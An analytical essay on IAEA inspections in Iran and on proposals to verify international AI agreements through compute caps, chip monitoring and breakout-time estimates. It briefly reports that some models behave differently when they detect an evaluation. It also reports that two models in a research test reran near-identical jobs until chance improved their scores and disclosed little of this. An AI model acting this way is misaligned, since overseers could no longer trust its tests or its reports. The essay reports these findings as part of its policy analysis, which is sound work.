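Satellite images cannot replace inspections. In early 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, and activity at Natanz and Fordow, but could not determine the purpose of either. Iran's entire stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent would weigh about 650 kg as gas, without its containers, so Iran could move it in a few trucks.

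Inspectors might be unable to account for all the uranium even with full access. Iran could, for example, show them 380 kg and say that the other 61 kg, more than enough for one bomb, had been lost in the bombing. Inspectors could look for uranium in the wreckage, but they could not weigh what had leaked away or lay scattered in a collapsed hall. At the Japanese fuel plant in Tokai, explaining missing plutonium took years, even in peacetime and with the building still standing.

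On November 13, 2026, the IAEA reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material in Iran, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA did not conclude that Iran had diverted any, but before the war its inspectors could at least verify the stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

### The enrichment plant at Isfahan

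Inspectors have never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025, the day before the war. The IAEA does not know the plant's exact location, whether it holds nuclear material, or whether it works. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel network where Iran stored uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

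In February 2026 Iran said the plant had been "subjected to" military attacks, but did not say whether it had contained uranium. The IAEA asked to examine the plant's design information, and offered to do this at the headquarters of Iran's nuclear agency in Tehran so that nobody would have to enter a bombed site. Iran had still not agreed by November, when the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned".

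The plant may be an empty hall, but it may also be a place where Iran could install a cascade close to its most enriched uranium. If Iran had still been applying modified Code 3.1, which requires early notice of new plants, inspectors might have known the location and layout long before the war. Instead, they had one day's notice of a visit, and the visit never took place.

### Iran's referral to the Security Council

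The IAEA Board adopted its finding of Iran's noncompliance on June 12, 2025. It recalled that finding in a resolution of June 10, 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), which has the same title as the IAEA report. The Board regretted that Iran had not remedied its noncompliance in the 12 months since the finding, and added the lack of access as a further failure. The vote was 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions. Some accounts date the original finding to June 2026, including the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), which attributes it to Iran's refusal to open the bombed sites.

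Iran blames the alleged violations on the attacks. Its foreign ministry spokesperson, Esmaeil Baghaei, made this argument in September, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The war helps explain why inspectors lost access, but it cannot explain the finding about uranium traces at undeclared sites, which came a day before the first strike.

The IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report noncompliance to the Security Council. The Board put this off at five meetings, from June 2025 to June 2026, to give Iran time to cooperate, according to the sponsors' statement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). On September 9, 2026, it voted 23 to 3 to report Iran, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

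The referral imposed no new sanctions, and Russia and China can veto any that other Council members propose. In a joint statement with Iran, they said the decision "lacks a legal basis". Within months of the Board's referral of Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. At a Council meeting in October 2026, Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). But inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites on November 19, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

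The Board's June 2025 resolution did not tell Iran to stop enriching uranium. A year later, the Board cited the restored Security Council order to suspend all enrichment. Suspension would limit latency directly, but the IAEA cannot verify whether Iran is obeying the order.

### Iran's reasons for refusing access

Najafi told the Board in September 2026 that safe access to the bombed plants was "materially impossible" because of military operations and threats of more. He pointed out that the IAEA had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons. He also cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which he said allows a state to suspend an obligation when unforeseen events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. He said Iran had not suspended its obligations and was "simply unable to perform them". That claim is hard to reconcile with the July 2025 law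 suspending cooperation.

The danger was real, as the United States launched air strikes on Iran on June 10, 2026, the day the Board demanded access, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). Western governments reply that the IAEA sees no current technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away. Grossi argues that Iran cannot make its cooperation conditional on an end to threats.

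Iran has not sent the IAEA the written report on its uranium that its safeguards agreement requires, and danger at the sites does not explain this either. Iran may fear that such a report would guide the next attack. That concern is understandable, but it is different from being unable to report. In a letter to the IAEA, Iran complained about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program and asked the agency to protect confidential information, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

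Iran says it will resume full safeguards once conditions permit. In September President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. In November Iran told the IAEA that discussions could not proceed under President Trump's threats, and that the "root causes" had to be addressed first. The IAEA suggested gradual steps that could allow inspectors to return before a wider settlement. On December 7 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency had no inspectors in Iran and that the country's leader had not authorized talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

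### A longer path or an unwatched one?

The strikes arguably lengthened Iran's path to a bomb. Iran's breakout time had been less than a week, and it lost every enrichment plant it was known to be operating. Before the second war, Grossi said Iran was not actively enriching uranium, although there was movement near the stockpile, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*. Supporters of the strikes can also argue that inspections had offered little protection because the breakout time was so short.

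The other reading is that the strikes left inspectors unable to find a uranium stock they could previously measure. Iran would now take the covert path, as Iraq did after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and breakout estimates are no guide to that path. Governments have to rely on their own intelligence to learn whether Iran has moved the uranium or installed a cascade, and they could miss a real effort or attack over a false alarm.

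The wars may also have given Iran more reason to want a weapon, as Iranian officials had warned. The attacks of February 2026 killed Khamenei, who had issued the religious decree that Iran cited as proof of its peaceful intentions.

Both readings are partly right. The strikes almost certainly delayed Iran's ability to build a larger arsenal, which would require new uranium, conversion plants and thousands of centrifuges. They probably also delayed a first bomb, but perhaps only by weeks or months if Iran can still reach its 60 percent uranium and has one working cascade. Nobody can measure that delay without access to the Isfahan tunnels and an inventory of Iran's centrifuges. The strikes also left Iranian engineers' knowledge largely intact, and Eslami said in December that domestic expertise would allow Iran to rebuild.

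The strikes look worse if diplomacy could have removed the uranium. Iran and the United States were negotiating before each war, and Washington wanted Iran to give up its uranium enriched to 60 percent. An agreement to ship it abroad or dilute it under inspection would have lengthened the path to a bomb by an amount inspectors could check. Whether Iran would have accepted such an agreement is unknown.

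## 2023 to 2026: proposals to verify AI agreements, and what they would still permit

Inspectors visited Iran's enrichment plants throughout the years when its breakout time fell from about a year to about a week. Several proposals made since 2023 would create a similar inspectorate for AI. Most would check how states use their computing power without limiting how much they own, so a state could comply fully and still come close to a dangerous capability. A draft agreement of November 2025 would also cap the size of training runs and restrict research. Governments have not agreed to either kind of inspection.

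An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which a computer adjusts during training. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialized AI chips over several months. They measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. Running one copy of a finished model, called inference, takes far fewer chips. "Compute" means the computing power used for training and inference.

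### From OpenAI's statement to an agency for AI

In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leading OpenAI, proposed a body like the IAEA to oversee superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Researchers had been drawing lessons for AI from nuclear history since at least 2015. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works. Some study the 1940s, when governments briefly considered putting atomic energy under international control. Others draw on theories of deterrence or the regulation of nuclear power plants. Works on international institutions often take the IAEA as a model because it sets standards, inspects, and promotes peaceful use.

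Many of these works also criticize the model. The IAEA has had trouble getting its findings enforced. Software changes quickly and is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies do much of the work on AI, and governments lack the shared view of the danger that they had after Hiroshima. These criticisms mostly concern whether an agency could catch a cheating state and make it stop. Hatz's list of common criticisms does not include latency, which is a problem even when nobody cheats.

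Defenders reply that inspectors could check chips instead of software. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that this could make verification about as manageable as it has been in nuclear arms control. Other researchers compare chips to uranium but acknowledge that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that a developer can release a trained model's weights publicly, which has no nuclear parallel.

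Hatz reasonably concludes that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. However, the review included only works that made recommendations for AI, so it may have left out some of the strongest rejections of the comparison.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed two linked institutions. An International AI Agency would monitor how countries regulate their largest training runs. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import state-of-the-art chips. Developers would have to notify their government of training runs above a compute threshold, and might eventually need its approval before training. By 2024, several governments had set or proposed such a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

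Belfield expects such controls to work partly because so few companies make AI chips. Each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

Access to the chips is also a reward for joining, much as access to nuclear technology was under the NPT. A state could therefore follow every rule and still accumulate the chips it would need if it later decided to break the agreement.

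### What corresponds to a centrifuge

The table matches the main parts of the nuclear problem with their nearest AI counterparts.

| Nuclear | AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | AI chips | Chips have far more civilian uses |
| Separative work (SWU) | Training compute (FLOP) | Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability |
| Stock of enriched uranium | Weights of trained models | A state can copy weights, and the original stays in place |
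| Diversion | A forbidden training run | No material goes missing |
| Secret enrichment plant | Secret data center, or chips scattered over many sites | A large data center needs much more power |

A forbidden training run is more like secretly misusing an enrichment plant than removing a cylinder of uranium from it. When a state diverts uranium, inspectors can look for a shortfall, but an operator who uses declared chips for undeclared work leaves every chip in place. Inspectors would have to account for how the chips were used over time as well as count them.

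A state might also openly train a model larger than an agreement allowed. This violation has no equivalent under ordinary nuclear safeguards, which set no limit on enrichment. The closest parallel is Iran's decision in 2019 to exceed the nuclear deal's 3.67 percent enrichment limit.

### Checking that a declaration is correct and complete

Baker, of the US research organization RAND, later worked with four colleagues on how such checks could operate. Their paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), starts from a framework used by the IAEA and draws on interviews with 18 experts. Companies and cloud providers would declare which large groups of chips they owned and what they had used them for, including the models, data and code. As in nuclear safeguards, these declarations would have to be correct and complete.

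Suppose a company declares that 10,000 chips spent March training a translation model. Inspectors would have four things to check:

- **Whether the training happened as declared.** They could rerun part of it and compare the results.
- **Whether the model follows the rules.** They could test the model or look for prohibited training data.
- **Whether the chips did anything else.** They could compare the declared work with the chips' power use.
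- **Whether the company or state has other chips.** They would have to search for hidden data centers and for scattered chips working together.

The first two checks show whether the declaration is correct, and the others show whether it is complete. Baker and colleagues judge the whole system by its weakest check, because a cheater would look for that one.

They describe six "layers" of verification. In principle, each could perform all four checks, so a cheater who defeated one layer would still face the others.

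One layer uses security features inside the chips. A chip with "secure boot" runs only approved system software, which could keep a signed record of the chip's work. Confidential Computing, another feature, could let an agreed program test a company's model without revealing the model to the inspectors. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions of this, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with the developer Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, and a government may not trust chips made by a rival's supplier.

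Two layers use equipment outside the chips. Network taps would copy the data that chips exchange, and sensors would record signals such as power use. Both could work with existing chips, but researchers still have to develop reliable ways to check the recordings against a declaration.

The remaining layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start using these with little preparation. How well these layers worked would depend on how many people a state needed in order to cheat, how loyal those people were, and how well they could lie.

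According to Baker and colleagues, the technical layers could probably be evaded unless substantial further research is done first. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend heavily on informants and spies.

Secrecy would matter at least as much to AI companies as it did to the centrifuge operators who wanted time to cover their machines before an inspection. A declaration would include weights and code, which are among an AI company's most valuable property. Inspectors would need secure computers that could check this information and release little more than a verdict.

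### Looking for hidden data centers

The IAEA learned in Iraq that a correct declaration can leave out an entire program. A hidden AI project might be easier to find than hidden centrifuges because it would draw more power, at least while the most capable models need thousands of chips. The small centrifuge plant that Marvin Miller described would draw less than 100 kilowatts, roughly what 100 high-end AI chips need with their servers and cooling.

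The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has estimated which AI computing sites governments could find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) measure sites by their number of H100s, a high-end Nvidia chip. They think a site with 100,000 H100s is easy to find because of its size and power use, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

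Governments could also track new chips from the factory, as inspectors in Iran counted centrifuge rotor tubes. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. But tracking new chips would not reveal the location of the many chips that companies and governments already own.

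### What a clean inspection would leave lawful

Baker and colleagues limit their verification scheme to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. This limit protects ordinary users from intrusive checks, but they acknowledge that small-scale use of an advanced model might also be dangerous.

Suppose an agreement requires governments to test every new advanced model before companies deploy it widely. A state buys a million chips and declares them all. It trains larger models each year, submits each for testing, and keeps the weights of those that fail. Its researchers also find ways to train better models with less compute. Inspectors would correctly report that the state had broken no rule, even though each year it would need less time to build the capability that worries other governments. Iran was in a similar position when inspectors measured its uranium enriched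 to 60 percent.

An agreement could instead forbid training beyond some limit, and the same methods could help verify compliance. But Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given capability indefinitely, because chips are becoming more numerous and powerful and algorithms are improving. They mainly want verification to give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before the capabilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could limit the making and buying of chips, and perhaps large experiments with algorithms, though in their scheme these limits are a costly extra.

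### MIRI's draft: a cap on training

MIRI's researchers believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it, and either could veto its technical body's decisions.

The table gives the draft's limits and how long 16 H100s would take to reach them. Scher and colleagues call the numbers their best guesses.

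| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques, and permission from US and Chinese inspectors on site | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from authorized exceptions such as self-driving cars | More than two years |

(A note in the draft describes the middle range as needing a report but no approval. The article itself requires written approval from both countries' inspectors.)

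A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would cover further training of existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. States would have 120 days to find and register their chips.

The cap is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft is therefore meant to stop development of more capable general-purpose models, whereas Belfield's proposal would regulate it.

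The draft treats unauthorized AI development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says, so inspectors would not have to prove what a state intended. This resembles the "red light" that the consultants of 1946 wanted. However, they also wanted an international agency to own the dangerous plants, whereas the draft would leave data centers in private hands.

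### Limits on research and chip production

A cap on compute alone would weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that pace, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what had previously taken 27 times as much compute. The draft would therefore ban or monitor research that could greatly improve general-purpose AI or reduce the compute it needs. It would also restrict work on better chips, training across scattered sites, and entirely new approaches to AI. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted.

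The draft would also let the United States and China jointly limit annual chip production to prevent "rapid breakout". Sales of chip-making equipment, even between members, would need both countries' agreement, because a country might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. The NPT leaves a similar path open for enrichment.

| Activity | Agreement that only verifies use | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
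| Owning chips | Lawful if declared | Lawful in monitored facilities; small clusters need no monitoring |
| Making more chips | Lawful | Lawful with tracking, unless the US and China set a limit |
| Research on better algorithms | Lawful | Banned or monitored if it would significantly advance general-purpose AI |
| Smaller training runs | Lawful | Free below 10²² FLOP; approval needed up to 10²⁴ |
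| Running existing models | Lawful, though wide deployment may require tests | Lawful, with monitoring of larger clusters |

MIRI's draft would limit latency much more than an agreement that only verified use, but it would leave the machines in place. The nuclear deal with Iran needed several limits at once to keep breakout time near a year. The draft has a firm limit on new training but no fixed limit on chips, and existing models could stay in use.

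Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state with many chips might break out before others could stop it. Destroying the chips would give other countries more time, but the world would lose their permitted uses. They chose monitoring instead, and expect strong verification and enforcement to make up for the shorter warning.

The draft would also permit more the later governments adopted it, because it lets existing models stay in use. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was not obvious existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence. They thought it much easier to detect the training of a new model than to ensure that an existing one was not doing dangerous research. Models have become much more capable since, so an agreement signed now would leave more powerful ones in use.

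### Could inspectors enforce the cap?

Accounting alone might not detect a run just above the cap at a large data center. On the draft's assumptions, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 100,000 of them perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. If inspectors could account for that work to within 1 percent, the error Miller assumed for plutonium, the uncertainty would be 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the amount that the draft forbids in a single run. The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho posed the same problem.

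MIRI's draft would combine accounting with limits on how chips could be used. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could require slow cables that allowed only inference. This would be like removing the pipes an operator needs to rearrange centrifuges to produce weapons-grade uranium. If inspectors still could not verify what some chips were being used for, the state would have to switch those chips off. An ordinary safeguards agreement gives the IAEA no such power over centrifuges.

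The limits on research would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could interview them, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organizations. A large secret project would probably attract attention. But a few people looking for a new approach might need only ordinary computers, and there are many researchers to monitor, since about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Nuclear inspectors can check seals and test for uranium particles, but AI inspectors would have no comparable way to detect what these researchers had discovered.

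Intrusion would also be a serious political obstacle. In 1971 industrial countries accepted safeguards partly because the rules limited intrusion. MIRI's draft would let foreign inspectors approve training code and would restrict what scientists could study, publish and teach. The draft concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Measuring what a model can do

A laboratory can determine uranium's enrichment from a particle of dust, but nobody can measure an AI model's capability that precisely. Evaluators give the model tasks and see how well it does. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have found a way to bring it out.

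Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that some recent models change their behavior when they detect an evaluation, and that full access to their weights and training records does not solve the problem. Inspectors could therefore misjudge a model even if a state declared it honestly. Rost also argues that disclosure becomes less useful as AI systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. This broader claim is a hypothesis based on one person's ratings of six arrangements, but the problem with testing does not depend on those ratings.

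Defenders of compute limits answer that inspectors do not have to measure capability. Belfield notes that developers can estimate a model's training compute beforehand but often learn what the model can do only after training it. MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict it, so they set the compute cap below the level at which they expect danger.

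Baker and colleagues separate verification from testing. Inspectors would first establish which models, data and code a state had used, then run the best tests available. Governments could adopt better tests later without rebuilding the inspection system. But someone would still have to choose rules that address the danger, which Baker and colleagues call an open problem.

Nuclear safeguards use approximations too, such as the IAEA's planning figure of 25 kg of uranium-235 for one bomb. But the physics of a bomb does not change, so an amount of uranium that is enough today will still be enough in 50 years, whereas a fixed amount of training compute can produce a more capable model as algorithms improve.

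The objection is therefore strongest against agreements that rely on testing finished models, because a misleading test could make a dangerous model look safe. It is weaker against a cap on compute, which inspectors could in principle verify without knowing what the model can do. But governments would have to keep lowering the cap or stop algorithms from improving. Inspectors would then have to find smaller groups of chips to enforce a lower cap, or monitor what scientists were working on to enforce a ban on research.

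### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Both governments announced the incident channel and a November dialogue after their leaders met in Washington in September 2026, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next summit that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

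Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on safety, which may be the same pledge. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

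None of these announcements included inspections or a limit on chips, training or research. The incident channel relies on each government to report its own problems. The pledge on military decisions covers how armed forces use AI and leaves both countries free to develop more capable systems.

US export controls limit China's access to chips. In November 2026, the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under license was the H200, which Bessent described as second-tier. That month the US government also tightened restrictions on Chinese companies renting computing power abroad. Like the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, these controls can slow other countries without their consent, but they do not limit what the supplier builds. They may also encourage China to make its own chips. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips,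 though he thought it was probably many years behind.

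## How close permitted computing power and research can bring a state to dangerous AI

AI breakout time is how long a state would need to get from what an AI agreement permits to a capability the agreement is meant to prevent. In 2015 negotiators could estimate Iran's nuclear breakout time to within a few months, because they knew how much uranium a bomb takes and how fast Iran's centrifuges worked. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI model, and the amount falls as researchers find better methods. But even rough calculations show which limits would keep a state far from such a model.

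### A pause modeled on the Iran deal

A proposal that appeared online in September 2026 would design a pause in AI development around breakout time, which is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one. The proposal sets limits so that this would take at least two to three years. A model would count as dangerous if, for example, it could improve itself without human involvement or help someone carry out a biological attack.

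Researchers already use AI models to develop the next ones. Each better model speeds up work on its successor, so the last fifth of the progress toward a dangerous capability should take less time than the fifth before it. A model 80 percent of the way there might be harmless in itself but leave governments too little time to detect work on the remaining 20 percent.

Governments would limit models and chips together, as the nuclear deal limited uranium and centrifuges. In the author's example, permitting OpenAI's GPT-6 with a given number of chips might leave about as much time before a state could build dangerous AI as permitting Claude Fable 5.0, an earlier model from Anthropic, with twice as many chips. The authority running the pause could tighten either limit. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, it could order developers to destroy their best permitted model and go back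 to an older one. If someone published the weights of a model above the limit, it could reduce the number of chips any company or state may hold.

The author admits that much of this is guesswork. The target of two to three years includes a wide margin for error, because the aim is to have at least one year to react. The author calls the one-year figure somewhat arbitrary and justifies it partly by noting that many organizations hold their top-level meetings once a year.

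The target would also be hard to reach. The author believed in September 2026 that AI was only one to two years from improving itself without human help, so a pause that permitted the best current models would already miss it. The author's "gut instinct" is that developers should destroy at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's newest models. But everyone would still have the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The author puts those models six to eight months behind, which gives a breakout time of about 1.5 to 2.7 years. Developers would probably need less time, since they would remember how they built the destroyed models. To get three years, governments would also have to take away chips.

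### Illustration: a forbidden run on permitted chips

Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train, ten times the threshold at which several governments have required or proposed reporting. Suppose also that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second. Both numbers are only illustrations. A state with 100,000 such chips would need:

*10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days*

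With a million chips, the run would take 29 days. At the higher speed that MIRI's draft agreement assumes for an H100, the times would be about 116 and 12 days. A state with a million chips could therefore finish the run within a month, which is how long the IAEA allows itself to detect the loss of weapons-grade uranium.

A million chips is no longer an unusual number. The American company Broadcom shipped AI chips with the computing power of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

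The same formula gives the number of chips a state could keep if governments wanted the run to take two years:

*10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 40,000 chips*

A state with a million chips would have to give up 96 percent of them.

These times cover only the main training run. A developer also has to gather data, connect the chips, recover from failures and refine the model afterwards. As with weaponization, a state could do much of this work beforehand, and many agreements would permit it.

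### Illustration: a fixed cap and better algorithms

Now suppose that an agreement caps every training run at 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the dangerous size. If algorithms improve so that a given capability takes a third as much compute each year, the cap stops protecting when the dangerous run has shrunk by a factor of 1,000:

*ln 1,000 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 6.3 years*

After that, a developer could train the dangerous model without breaking the rule. But as the table shows, breakout time would become very short well before then.

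| Years of progress | Compute for the dangerous model | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 290 days | 29 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 96 days | 10 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 32 days | 3 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 11 days | 1 day |
| 6.3 | 10²⁴ (within the cap) | 7 hours | 40 minutes |

(The shortest times are unrealistic, because developers cannot split one run efficiently among so many chips.)

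To keep the run two years away, governments would have to cut the permitted number of chips by two thirds every year, from 40,000 to about 13,000 and then to about 4,400. If they did not limit chips, breakout time would fall even faster than in the table. Epoch AI found that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If a state's computing capacity grew at that pace while algorithms improved threefold a year, its breakout time would fall from 290 days to 37 after one year and to about five after two.

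A state's stock of permitted models would affect its breakout time less than Iran's stock of enriched uranium affected Iran's. Enriching uranium to 4 percent takes most of the enrichment work that a bomb requires. Training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP takes only 0.1 percent of the computation in a 10²⁷ FLOP run, so breakout time would depend almost entirely on chips and methods. The exception is any larger model that already exists when the agreement begins, which a state could train further or use to speed up research.

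### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The assumption of threefold progress a year comes from an estimate MIRI's researchers cited in 2025. The pace may have increased since, because AI companies now use their own models for much of their research.

The best evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

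The doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check the reasoning behind the 80 percent.

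Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the doubling is real, research methods must be improving more than twice as fast as before. A model's capability depends on both the compute used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to make up the whole difference, and Cotra estimates that they are improving two to three times as fast as before.

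In the fixed-cap example, doubling the rate of progress turns a threefold yearly improvement into a ninefold one, and the cap stops protecting after 3.1 years instead of 6.3. Tripling it shortens that to 2.1 years. These figures assume that research is unrestricted. Researchers need chips for experiments, so an agreement that restricted both chips and research would slow progress, though nobody knows by how much.

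Cotra also estimates that AI now lets Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast. The estimate depends on a simple model in which labor and experiments matter equally, and Cotra calls it very uncertain.

AI models still do badly at research when they work alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Owen and Bye credited GPT-5.6 Sol's method with 15 percent of the human method's gain, after adjusting for the slower training it caused. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and they disclosed little or nothing about this in their reports. Newer models that apparently remembered the human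 method still failed to match it fully.

This result comes from one task, and Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast. Their result is also compatible with METR's, because a model that cannot complete a research project may still save researchers a great deal of time. A state trying to break out would have skilled researchers, so METR's estimate is the better guide to breakout time. Owen and Bye's result is mainly evidence that the state would still need those researchers.

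### What a delay in training buys

In November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company's smaller-scale research continued during the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

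In the model, a pause in pretraining achieves so little because research goes on. When the company starts the run, it can use whatever its researchers learned during the pause. Iran would have gained in a similar way if it had switched off its cascades for six weeks while its engineers kept improving and installing centrifuges.

The group expects more from a "waiting period", during which a company may not use a new model to develop better ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Lifland writes that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, which would postpone these events by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept to it throughout. All these estimates are medians of wide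 ranges from a single forecasting model, and they cannot be checked against any past pause. The comparison between the two measures is more reliable than the exact delays.

### How quickly others catch up

A state that did not want to train a dangerous model could wait for someone else to publish one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight models' scores on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

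Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found gaps of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The private results are probably the better measure of general ability, because a developer can tune a model to a public test. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

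The gap measured in all these studies is a good guide to how soon a capability becomes available for download, but it does not show how quickly followers could overtake a leader that had stopped. Some developers train their models partly on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. If the leader paused, these developers would have nothing better to learn from, so the gap may exaggerate how fast a country could advance alone.

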